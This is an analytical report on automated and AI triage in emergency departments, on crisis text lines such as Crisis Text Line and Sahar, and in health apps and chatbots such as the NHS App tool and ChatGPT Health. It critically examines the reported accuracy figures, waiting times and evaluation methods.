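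Other hospital software predicts only whether a patient will be admitted. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a two-month study at seven hospitals that compared the admission predictions of over 500 nurses with those of a model trained on more than a million visits. Across nearly 50,000 visits, adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy. Predicting admission helps a hospital plan its beds, but admission is a poor measure of urgency, since a frail man with a mild chest infection may need a bed tonight and still come to little harm by waiting an hour for a doctor.

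### The Istanbul trial

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a very large effect on deaths in a trial of 18,000 adults at a state hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in autumn 2024. Nurses triaged 6,000 patients with software from the Polish company Infermedica, 6,000 with the ESI and 6,000 with the Manchester Triage System, a set of flowcharts common in Europe. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester triage (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47) and 39% lower than with the ESI. Average waits were 15 minutes with Infermedica, 25 with the ESI and 35 with Manchester triage.

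The first problem is that the results imply that about 6% of the Manchester group died before leaving the emergency department, which is very hard to believe. The paper's tables do not give the number of deaths, but a confidence interval narrows as deaths increase, so its width allows a rough estimate. That estimate is around 375 deaths in the Manchester group and 150, or about 2.5% of patients, in the Infermedica group. Yet the trial excluded anyone who arrived with unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment. At Kaiser's hospitals, which excluded no such patients, only 1.3% of emergency visits ended in intensive care.

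A 20-minute difference in waiting could not account for the gap of around 225 deaths between the groups either. Even if all 6,000 patients in the Manchester group had the most dangerous kind of aortic tear and were dying at the top rate of 2% per hour, waiting 20 more minutes would lead to about 40 more deaths. Most of these patients presumably had much milder problems.

The groups do not look comparable. The paper's "poor risk" category includes 20.0% of the Manchester patients and 9.9% of the Infermedica patients, and the groups are too large for chance to explain the gap. The paper defines the category using vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses. If it describes patients as they arrived, the Manchester group was sicker. If it instead depends on the triage system used, adjusting for triage category, as the analysis did, removes part of the effect that the trial was meant to measure.

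Other details are odd. In the satisfaction survey, which 12,800 patients answered on a ten-point scale, every Infermedica patient gave a score from 8 to 10, every ESI patient from 7 to 9, and every Manchester patient from 6 to 8. The averages are 9.0, 8.0 and 7.0, and the spread is almost exactly what it would be if each group's three scores were equally common. Thousands of people leaving a crowded hospital do not normally answer like that. The error rates supposedly come from reviews of 300 charts per group, but the ESI group's rate of 2.17% would mean errors in 6.5 charts.

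The study's design is also unclear, because Boğa calls it both randomised and observational. The study excluded people who came back during the study period, which nobody could have known on their first visit. The ethics committee's approval is dated June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit.

Infermedica advertises "61% lower odds of mortality" from *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, a study it says it did not conduct or sponsor. Boğa, the only author, reports no ties to Infermedica and warns that the study cannot establish cause. The journal's page for the study shows no correction, and PubMed lists no published criticism. A buyer should disregard the 61% figure unless independent researchers can check the patient-level data.

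### What a high AUC leaves out

Most studies of triage software run a model on old records and report its AUC, without testing it on live patients. A review by Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found an average AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find an AUC anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. In four studies that compared AI with conventional triage on the same patients, the AI model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

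Many of the random pairs of patients used to calculate an AUC are easy to rank, such as one with septic shock and one with a sprained ankle. A model can therefore have a high AUC and still do poorly on difficult decisions about patients near the threshold, such as two elderly people who both feel weak. Ashour and El-Banna warn that AUC does not show whether a model beats conventional triage at the thresholds hospitals use, or whether it improves patient outcomes. They also found that studies often failed to report calibration properly or to test the model at another hospital.

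To show what better discrimination might mean in practice, they modelled several scenarios, in which AI-assisted triage missed 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits and raised 45 to 120 more false alarms. These projections depend on assumed thresholds and rates of illness. The Kaiser figures imply that nurses there missed roughly 100 critically ill patients per 10,000 visits, so the software would prevent roughly 12% to 38% of these misses, with three or four more false alarms for each extra patient caught. That seems worthwhile in a department with spare capacity, but less so in a crowded one, where false alarms lengthen the wait of urgent patients who are still missed.

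### Language models on real records

Early tests of language models used the same kind of pairs. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave GPT-4 the clinical notes of two adult patients at a time and asked which was more urgent. Becker's Hospital Review's *Can AI triage emergency room patients?* reports that GPT-4 was right in 89% of 10,000 pairs, judged against the patients' ESI levels. On a subset of 500 pairs, it scored 88% and a physician scored 86%. UCSF's own article, *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024), presented this as AI matching a doctor at prioritising patients.

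A newer model did worse on a different population. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, tested GPT-5-mini on pairs drawn from 228,104 children's visits, and it picked the more urgent child 73% of the time. GPT-5-mini was more accurate when the two children's levels were further apart, so a score on a pair test depends heavily on how many close calls the researchers include, and this lower score does not mean that language models are getting worse. Scores also depend on which patients the researchers leave out. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) uses records from a Boston hospital and keeps only visits with every triage field filled in. Patients who arrive in cardiac arrest are among the most likely to have missing fields, because staff are busy resuscitating them.

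All three tests used the level a nurse had chosen as the right answer. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) used a better standard, but covered only 236 patients at one Hong Kong hospital. Two senior nurses independently reviewed each triage note without seeing the original category or what happened later, and a third settled disagreements. The model, DeepSeek-V3, chose one of five categories for each patient, once from the note alone and once after a search program had given it relevant sections of the local triage guidelines and similar cases from a database of 3,000 visits to the same hospital the following year.

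| | Note alone | With guidelines and similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the senior nurses | 54.2% | 80.2% |
| Overtriage (three broad bands) | 28.8% | 12.7% |
| Undertriage (three broad bands) | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The extra material mainly corrected the model's tendency to rate cases as too urgent. This is cheaper for a service than training a new model because it needs only a written guideline and a few thousand recorded cases. In a pilot, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3.

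Wong and Wong also checked the rankings against what later happened to 226 of the patients. Of the 130 whose illness took a serious course, the model with the extra material had ranked 124 as high-risk and the original nurses 117. The difference is only seven patients, but it is evidence that a language model can do more than imitate nurses, because the nurses' mistakes no longer counted as correct answers.

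A model can also be good at diagnosis without being good at triage. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in *Science* that gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real emergency patients in Boston. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model's diagnosis at the triage stage was correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. Knowing the likely disease helps with triage, but the study did not have the model decide which patients should go first.

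In practice, facts often arrive one at a time. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (September 2026) tested models on triage conversations, with the ESI rules in the prompt. The models gave too much weight to the first complaint and too little to what came out later. In a front-end, that would undo much of the value of follow-up questions. If the man with the heavy arm had first asked for an appointment about his shoulder, a later answer about trouble speaking should change his rank completely.

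Tests on hospital records use older models than the ones vendors sell, partly because hospitals are slow to release data. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, but on 50 invented cases. Invented cases are useful for finding dangerous mistakes because they can include rare emergencies and deliberately misleading clues. They cannot be used to estimate how many false alarms a model would raise on a typical day, because the researchers choose how many of the patients are urgent.

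## How automated triage has worked on crisis lines

A crisis line offers conversation to people in acute distress, usually by phone, text message or web chat. Most users are anonymous, so a triage system must rely on what they type in the first minute or two, without vital signs or medical records. Many lines can't answer everyone, so a person's urgency ranking can determine whether they get an answer. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) reports that the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline responded to about 30% of its chats and 56% of its text messages in 2020.

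### Three versions of Crisis Text Line's system

Crisis Text Line (2026) reports over 12 million conversations in the United States since 2013. Its counsellors are trained volunteers. At first they read the waiting messages themselves and judged who needed help most, which was slow, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster*.

The first automatic version used a list of 50 words, including "die", "cut" and "suicide", that staff had chosen mostly by instinct. If any of them appeared in a person's opening messages, the software moved that person to the top of the queue and highlighted them in orange. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) gives examples of its errors. The software flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" because it contained a listed word, but it didn't move the sender of "I am walking towards the bridge"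 up the queue because that message contained none.

The second version learned from counsellors, who fill in a survey after each conversation. Developers took the opening messages of people whom counsellors had rated as high-risk, and measured how closely each word or phrase was associated with that rating. The measure, pointwise mutual information, can be written as:

PMI = log( P(high risk, given the phrase) / P(high risk) )

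Suppose 5% of all texters are high-risk, but 40% of those who write "the bridge" are. The ratio of the two rates is 8, so the phrase gets a positive score. If only 2% of people who write "my friend died" are high-risk, the ratio is 0.4 and the score is negative. The new version flagged a message the word list had missed, from someone who wrote that they wanted to take their life, and it stopped flagging people mourning a friend's suicide.

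In a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, the software raised 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and had a 13% lower miss rate. If the 13% is a relative reduction, the software would miss about 35 high-risk people for every 40 the word list missed. Crisis Text Line also reported an accuracy of 90.2%, but this is hard to interpret without knowing the share of texters at imminent risk. If the share were 5%, software that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate.

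The third version, a group of neural networks, drew on 65 million messages. It was trained on conversations that counsellors had tagged "Suicide", although that tag describes the topic, not the degree of danger. Crisis Text Line defines imminent risk as having suicidal thoughts, a plan, the means to carry it out, and a time frame of 24 hours or less. Many people whose conversations get the tag will not meet all four conditions.

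### What the published figures cover

Most of the figures for Crisis Text Line's system come from the service itself. *Detecting Crisis* introduced the neural networks, *Data Philosophy* describes how the service copes with surges in demand, and *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* is a statement it issued during the dispute over its data sharing. The service's chief data scientist gave an earlier figure in *Caring Magazine*.

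| Date | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | High-risk texters answered in 39 seconds on average, in the two days after the US election | Caring Magazine |
| After December 2017 | 86% of people at severe imminent risk identified; service "positioned" to answer 94% of high-risk texters in under 5 minutes | Crisis Text Line |
| 2019 | 93% of high-risk texters answered in under 5 minutes during five surges | Crisis Text Line |
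| Early 2022 | 86% "effective" at identifying texters at imminent risk | Crisis Text Line |
| 2023 | Median wait of high-risk texters cut from 8 minutes to 3 | Swaminathan and colleagues |

Crisis Text Line's 86% figure is its software's sensitivity, meaning the share of urgent cases it flags. The service published no false alarm rate with it, and without one the figure is hard to judge, because software that flagged everybody would score 100%. The figure was the same in 2022 as about four years earlier, though the service had collected three times as many messages by then. Either the extra data made no difference or nobody had measured the sensitivity again.

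The 94% figure is the share of high-risk texters that the service thought it was "positioned to" answer within five minutes. The 93% figure for 2019 is an actual result, but it covers only five surges. If "high-risk texters" means the people the software flagged, both percentages leave out the 14% of people in danger whom it missed. If the software flagged 86% of people in danger and the service answered 94% of those within five minutes, about 81% of people in danger would get a prompt answer, plus any missed people who wrote at a quiet time.

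The fall from 8 minutes to 3 is a second-hand figure from Swaminathan and colleagues. They also report that the slowest quarter of high-risk texters previously waited more than 35 minutes and afterwards more than 11, an improvement that probably matters more than the change in the median. But if a quarter of high-risk texters still wait more than 11 minutes, 93% cannot get an answer within five. The figures may come from different periods, or one may count the people whom the software flagged and the other those whom counsellors later judged to be in danger. It is worth finding out who classified users as "high-risk" before quoting a waiting time for them.

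The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that waits became shorter for other texters too. Reordering a queue cannot shorten everyone's wait by itself, but the claim is plausible because the software also freed time that counsellors had been spending on reading the queue.

Crisis Text Line still uses AI to rank its queue. In late 2025, Interconnected described a system that moves messages suggesting suicidal thoughts or self-harm to the top. The only newer public accuracy figure appears to be the 89% sensitivity that Swaminathan and colleagues report for a pair of models, one for suicidal risk and one for self-harm in progress.

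A better model might not help much, because the service has so little information when it ranks people. The version that the chief data scientist described read a texter's first three messages. In a broadcast carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020), chief executive Nancy Lublin said that the best time to ask someone directly about suicide is between the 8th and 20th message. Counsellors therefore ask the most useful question only after the service has ranked the texter.

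### The Crisis Message Detector

Swaminathan and colleagues built their system for Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online to more than 200,000 patients. Patients use its chat to reschedule appointments or ask about medication, and a few use it to say that they want to die. The software helps a crisis team find those few:

1. A filter looks for 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "feel terrible". About 90% of messages contain none of them and go no further.
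2. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, gives each remaining message a probability of being a crisis. It uses phrases of one to five words, and gives more weight to those that are common in the message but rare elsewhere.
3. Every ten minutes, a script posts the messages above a threshold to a channel in the workplace chat program Slack.
4. A crisis specialist reads each post, with a link to the patient's record, and marks the flag as appropriate or not.

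Staff still read the unflagged messages in the ordinary way, so a miss means a delay and not necessarily silence.

To set the threshold, the team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one crisis. They settled on 20. If the model is calibrated, flagging a message with probability p of being a crisis is then worthwhile when 20p > 1 − p, which means p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. But the paper lists a threshold of 1%.

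In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages. The filter let through 9,795, of which 529 were crises. Judging from the published percentages, the model flagged about 780 messages and specialists confirmed 516 of them as crises (sensitivity 97.5%, positive predictive value 66%). Specialists had about 25 messages a day to read, of which about 17 were crises. That is a very good yield when only about one message in 200 is a crisis.

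The 97.5% figure excludes crises that the filter discarded. The paper's text gives 4 of these, but one of its tables lists 28, so sensitivity for the whole system was 96.8% or 92.6%, depending on which count is correct. Even the lower figure may be too high, because nobody reread the unflagged messages for the study. Swaminathan and colleagues counted a miss only if staff came across the crisis in some other way and recorded it, so a crisis message that both the software and the staff overlooked was treated as correctly unflagged. The definition of a crisis also included ambiguous messages such as "I need help", so a flag was more likely to be counted as correct than if it had to mean immediate danger.

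Without the model, the filter alone would have caught the 13 crises that the model missed over the month, but specialists would have had to read about 316 messages a day instead of 25. At ten seconds each, that is 53 minutes a day instead of 4. They would have read about 690 extra messages for each additional crisis caught, far above the team's own standard of 20, so by that standard the model is well worth having. A smaller service with a few dozen filtered messages a day could reasonably do without it.

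### Why the same detector scored 0.82 and 0.98

The detector had an AUC of 0.98 in October but only 0.82 in an earlier test on 481 old messages, mainly because the two tests used different kinds of non-crisis messages. Crises are so rare that a random sample would have contained hardly any, so for the earlier test the researchers looked up patients with a recorded crisis and labelled everything they had written in the seven days before it. Many of the non-crisis messages in that test therefore came from people close to a crisis. One began "I want nothing. I used to want things". The non-crisis messages in October were mostly easier to tell from a crisis, such as a note of thanks.

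Such easy comparisons raise the AUC, as they do in tests on emergency patients. At the same listed threshold of 1%, specificity was 97% in October and 12% in the earlier test. In the earlier test, the messages that the model should not have flagged came from patients already in trouble, and it flagged 88% of them.

Swaminathan and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to crises being rarer in October. As a check, they randomly removed non-crisis messages until crises were as common as in the earlier test, and the AUC fell to 0.82. This drop is odd because removing messages at random doesn't make the remaining ones harder to classify, so the AUC should have stayed near 0.98. The threshold is also puzzling. The median non-crisis message in October had a predicted probability of 1.9%, so a threshold of 1% should have flagged more than half of those messages, yet the specificity was 97%.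 A service copying the system would need to know which threshold was actually used.

### From nine hours to ten minutes

After the launch, the daily median time for a specialist to deal with a message was between 8 and 13 minutes, compared with an average of over 9 hours before. (*Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises*, an article by Stanford's AI institute, puts the earlier figure at 10 hours.) Specialists usually handled a post within a minute of seeing it. Nearly all of the remaining delay came before the post appeared, so running the script more often than every ten minutes would presumably shorten it.

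The two times measure different things. The 9 hours is an average, which a few messages left over a weekend can push up, while the later figure is a median. The 9 hours also seems to cover chat messages in general, whereas the later figure covers only those the software flagged, so it excludes the crises the software missed. And the later time is measured only until a specialist presses a button in Slack, which may be some time before anyone contacts the patient.

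A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the software's effect from that of other factors, such as specialists starting to watch a dedicated channel and the company paying attention to response times. A rota of people skimming new messages might have achieved much of the same improvement. These factors seem unlikely to explain the whole drop from hours to minutes, but it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the model. It is also unclear whether patients came to less harm, because the study did not measure that.

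### Telling imminent danger from suicidal thoughts

*Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could identify the most urgent cases among suicidal people who contacted the Israeli chat service Sahar. This is harder than distinguishing suicidal people from everyone else. The study compared 312 chats in which the person seemed likely to attempt suicide within hours or days with 2,997 chats involving suicidal thoughts but no such urgency. The model counted expressions from a list of psychological themes, such as pain tolerance, loneliness or having a specific plan. Its AUC was 0.69. It found 49% of the imminent cases, and 47% of its flags were correct.

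| Test | What the software had to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis Message Detector, October 2022 | Crises from everyday messages | 0.98 |
| SafeUT | Moderate or higher risk from low risk | 0.90 |
| Crisis Message Detector, old messages | Crises from messages often written shortly before one | 0.82 |
| Sahar | Imminent suicide risk from general suicide risk | 0.69 |

The models also differ, so the table is not a controlled comparison. Counting phrases is a crude method, and a modern language model might do better on Sahar's chats. But the order in the table is what we would expect if the difficulty depends mostly on how similar the two groups are. Everyone in the Sahar study talked about suicide, so the vocabulary that gives other systems their high scores did not help distinguish the groups. *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats* (Grimland, 2024), an earlier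 Sahar study, had the easier task of separating suicidal chats from the rest.

Expressions of depression, emotional pain and feeling like a burden were more typical of the less urgent chats, in which people described long-term suffering. People in imminent danger were more likely to write that they had just taken pills. A front-end that ranks chats by how unhappy someone sounds could therefore put the less urgent ones first.

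The labels are also a weakness, because a chat counted as imminent if the volunteer and an on-call supervisor had brought in the police or the child protection bureau. The best predictor was a specific plan with intent, but disclosing one usually leads the volunteer to call the supervisor, so the model was partly learning the hotline's own procedure, as Levi-Belz and colleagues acknowledge. Clues also kept appearing as the chats went on. Self-harm, for example, became a useful predictor only about 40% of the way through, so software that reads opening messages would probably score even lower.

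Whether a crisis line needs to solve this problem depends on how many of its users are suicidal. At Open Up in Hong Kong, about 23% of first conversations touched on suicide or self-harm, and about 7% carried a high or crisis risk rating, according to data in *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling* (Xu, Chan and colleagues, 2024). On the helpline with one counsellor, nine arrivals an hour and six-minute conversations, the 7% would wait 5.8 minutes on average if only they went first. If all 23% went first, they would wait 6.8 minutes. Even with 20 arrivals an hour, twice what the counsellor can handle, those waits would be only about 7 and 11 minutes. These estimates assume perfect flags and equally long conversations, but they suggest that a line can often put everyone who mentions suicide or self-harm first and leave the finer judgment to a counsellor.

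### The ReachOut forum

ReachOut, an Australian mental health service, runs a forum where people aged 14 to 25 support one another while staff and trained volunteers moderate it. Milne, McCabe and Calvo (2019), in *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage*, added software that labels every post green, amber, red or crisis. Moderators see a to-do list of the amber, red and crisis posts that still need a reply. They can leave green posts to other members.

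The software was good at separating green posts from the rest, with an F-measure of 0.84, but scored only 0.60 at separating red and crisis posts from the others. The F-measure combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one score. Milne and colleagues argue that the first boundary matters more because it determines which posts reach the list.

The researchers compared three periods: the four years before the launch, the four months after it when moderators had the software but no training, and almost eleven months after the training. They also ran the software on posts from before the launch, so the labels are comparable across all three periods.

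| Label | Median time to reply: before | After launch | After training | Share answered: before | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 2 h 23 min | 47 min | 29 min | 81% | 82% |
| Red | 2 h 10 min | 42 min | 26 min | 76% | 80% |
| Amber | 2 h 9 min | 33 min | 30 min | 65% | 60% |
| Green | 38 min | 22 min | 33 min | 34% | 44% |

This is one of the few studies to report what happened to low-priority messages, and on these figures the response to them did not get worse. Moderators answered more green posts than before, and slightly faster. They answered fewer amber posts, but they had been trained to step in on those only if other members had not.

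Reply times improved for everyone at once, which suggests that ReachOut also gained capacity. New volunteers did arrive at the time of the training, but they can't explain the whole change because the biggest drop in reply times came before they joined. The statistics for crisis posts are less clear. The paper's summary reports no significant effect of the software after accounting for the number of active moderators, while its results section reports a significant effect. There were only 37 crisis posts in the four months after launch.

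Since the software assigned all the labels, any urgent post that it wrongly marked green in the final period is among that period's 22,008 green posts, and its wait counts towards the green median. Milne and colleagues worry that moderators who trust the list will stop looking elsewhere. They let ordinary members add posts to it, which is an easy safeguard on a forum where everybody can read everything. A private text line can't do the same, because its users can't see each other's conversations.

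### A few people who come back often

A front-end that scores each message separately ignores how often the sender has written before. This matters on crisis lines because a few users can create much of the work. *The Opportunities and Challenges of the First Three Years of Open Up* (Yip, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that 0.5% of users had visited more than 50 times and accounted for 21.3% of all sessions.

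Xu and colleagues followed 26,910 Open Up users for a year from their first contact. Most made contact only once. Seventy people came back nearly every week, with a median of 115 contacts each, and accounted for 14.5% of all sessions. Their first conversations lasted 81 minutes on average, compared with 55 for people who never returned.

It would be a mistake to move frequent users down the queue. In their first conversation, 12 of the 70 (17%) were at high or crisis risk, compared with 6% of one-time users. Twelve is a small number, but these figures don't support the idea that frequent users are wasting anyone's time. Xu and colleagues suggest offering them scheduled sessions with the same counsellor at quiet times, so they don't have to explain their situation again each time. Open Up already offers some users four to six online appointments.

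Scheduling could help the rest of the queue more than a better ranking would. If the helpline with nine arrivals an hour moved 14.5% of its conversations to separate appointments, the average first-come, first-served wait would fall from 54 minutes to about 20. However, frequent users are hard to recognise. Open Up identifies users by phone number, social media account or internet address, and a whole school may share one address. The counts above are therefore approximate, and it would be dangerous for a front-end to treat everyone at that school as a single frequent user.

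### Deaths, attempts and the people moved back

None of these studies shows that automated triage prevented a suicide or an attempt. Crisis Text Line describes a texter who had just overdosed on a record-breaking evening in December 2017. The software moved them to the top of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found them within an hour. The case shows how triage could save a life, but not how often it does, or what happened to anyone the software overlooked that evening.

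Open Up's data come a little closer to measuring an outcome. Yip and colleagues report that the risk level fell during 85.3% of high-risk and crisis sessions. However, they compared each session's highest level with its final level, so the comparison could only show a fall or no change. The figure also describes what happened during the conversation, not how soon it began.

The gap exists partly because attempts are rare and users are anonymous. Suppose 1% of high-risk texters attempted suicide within a week, and faster answers reduced this to 0.9%. A trial would have to follow about 150,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the largest services could run one, and they would need a way to find out what happened to people whose names they don't know.

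Services whose software uses a threshold could run a cheaper study. People who score just above the threshold get an answer quickly and people just below it wait, although the two groups are almost equally at risk. Comparing them would show how the wait itself affects outcomes that a service can observe, such as leaving before anyone answers or needing an ambulance.

It should be much easier to report how long people waited when the software moved them back. Crisis Text Line aims to answer high-risk texters within 30 seconds and everyone within five minutes, according to Experience Magazine, but its published results are about high-risk texters. Its counsellors already rate risk after every conversation, so the service could identify texters who were in danger but weren't flagged, and publish how long they waited.

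## How apps and chatbots perform when they meet the public first

If a health app wrongly tells someone to rest at home, that person is no longer in a queue, unlike a texter whom a crisis line has ranked too low. A maximum wait or second reader therefore can't correct the mistake. The app also has to rely on what people think to mention, because no nurse examines them.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional.

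### The NHS App tool

A patient describes a problem in the NHS App, and the triage tool chooses each new question based on the answers so far, sometimes asking for a photo. It then writes a summary for the GP practice. According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits*, a clinician reviews the summary, and the patient gets a call or text message about what to do next.

NHS England describes a second route, in which the tool itself directs the patient to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, A&E, a community service or self-care. It is unclear whether a clinician always checks that advice first. In *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*, Clow and Hope wrote in May 2026 that the app's AI triage "will include clinical review". But in their example of the future app, an imaginary 39-year-old with a four-week cough answers some questions and books diagnostic tests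 within minutes, and they don't mention a clinician. Anyone approving such a tool should find out who reads a request before the tool tells the patient to stay at home.

The first trial took place at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients. NHS England reports that 29% fewer people queued on the phone and that patients remained as satisfied as before. In July 2026 it announced that the tool would reach more than 200,000 patients within a year, before the national rollout is complete in April 2028. These patients are in London, where later that month the NHS roadmap for the app listed trials as under way. Patients can still contact their practice in the usual ways.

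The 29% figure is little evidence of how well the tool triages. If 100 people used to queue on the phone on a Monday and 71 do now, the other 29 may have gone to a pharmacist, or they may have sent requests through the app that a clinician has to read. The clinician may also have to read requests from people who would never have phoned. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice had less work overall. NHS England's announcement also doesn't give the share of urgent patients the tool recognised, or say what happened to those it sent elsewhere.

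An 18-month University of Oxford evaluation at the same practice should provide some of the missing evidence. It is studying a system that combines what patients type with their medical history, so two people who report the same symptoms could get different priorities if one has a dangerous history. The university doesn't say whether this is the tool from the pilot. The evaluation will measure waits for same-day care, continuity of care and value for money. It ends in August 2027, by which time the NHS App tool should already have reached its 200,000 patients.

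A broader evaluation is due by the end of January 2027. Its protocol, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), describes the evidence on AI triage at first contact as limited and often about expected rather than measured benefits. It gives a range of about 48% to 90% for the accuracy of digital symptom checkers.

### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

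OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York began testing it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases by changing four details:

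- the patient's race;
- the patient's sex;
- whether the patient mentioned a misleading comment, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious;
- whether something such as a lack of transport made it hard to get care.

The chatbot had to choose one of four answers each time: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had decided which answers were right.

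The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies comes from 64 responses about just two illnesses. Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned an asthma attack in a man whose inhaler had not helped after four uses, and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In a supplementary test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of the chatbot's 128 responses undertriaged the case. Pooling the two sets gives a rate of 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general use, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose.

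The explanations that came with the wrong answers are more informative than the error rate. In the asthma case, the chatbot noted that carbon dioxide was building up in the man's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but played this down because he could still speak in full sentences. It confused severity with urgency, judging him mainly by his present state when he was not yet gravely ill but was getting worse.

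The chatbot also overtriaged 65% of the cases that patients could have handled at home, mostly by recommending a routine appointment. It sent none of them to the emergency department. Adding findings such as laboratory results raised accuracy on these cases from 34% to 95%, but most people at home don't have such results.

In borderline cases, 13% of recommendations changed when friends or family made misleading comments, compared with 3% without such comments. Ramaswamy and colleagues stress that most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but only 21 of 40 were, and nearly all the changed answers were still clinically acceptable.

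OpenAI disputed the method. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that people don't typically use ChatGPT Health this way, because it is built for conversations in which they answer follow-up questions, and that it was available only to a limited number of users. The company also says the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but that is a weak defence for a tool that tells people how soon to see a doctor.

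### How the answer format changes the score

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested the objection about method in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave the 60 Mount Sinai cases, without the 16 variants, to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in Australia. The models received each case either in the original wording or as a message a patient might write, and answered either by choosing a letter or in free text.

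| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergency responses undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Own words | 35% |
| Patient's message | Letter | 21% |
| Patient's message | Own words | 50% |

The rate therefore depends heavily on the format, but part of this effect comes from the scoring scale, which has no level for "today". When the models answered patients' messages in their own words, they typically advised being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The scoring software had to classify these answers as either 24–48 hours or the emergency department now. It often chose 24–48 hours, which counted as undertriage. A clinician who reviewed two of the answers considered them safe. A service that offers same-day appointments should test its front-end on a scale that includes them.

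The asthma case without test results scored badly in every format, so format doesn't explain all the poor scores. But the clinician doubted that this case was an emergency, so some of the "errors" may be disagreements between doctors.

In about 60% of the answers the models gave in their own words, whether to go to hospital depended on something the patient had to check or watch for. This advice is reasonable for someone who owns a glucose meter and will use it, but much less safe for someone who closes the app after the first paragraph.

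OpenAI's defence also depends on the chatbot asking the right questions, and *CARE-Bench* suggests that models often don't. Hua and colleagues built 500 cases in which the patient's information arrives in up to three stages, and tested 11 models on a subset of them. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 33.5% of answers, even with an instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. GPT-5.5 helped to write the cases and also classified the answers, so the exact share is uncertain.

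In one of their examples, they told ChatGPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" It advised sitting down and drinking water, then gave a long list of symptoms that would justify calling an ambulance, then listed common causes, and asked questions only at the end. A dizzy person may not read as far as the questions. A front-end could instead give one line of safety advice, ask one question, and wait for the reply.

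### Newer models and the cost of caution

Most tests of recent models find more false alarms than missed emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases. In 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), the chatbots recommended assessment within 24–48 hours instead of immediately. Of all their errors, 97% overstated the urgency. They did worst on cases that needed assessment within a week, getting only 20% right.

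When the chatbots missed an emergency, they often identified that the person was getting much worse but gave a lower rating because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. They also reported high confidence in all 23 wrong answers. A service therefore can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to decide which answers a clinician should check.

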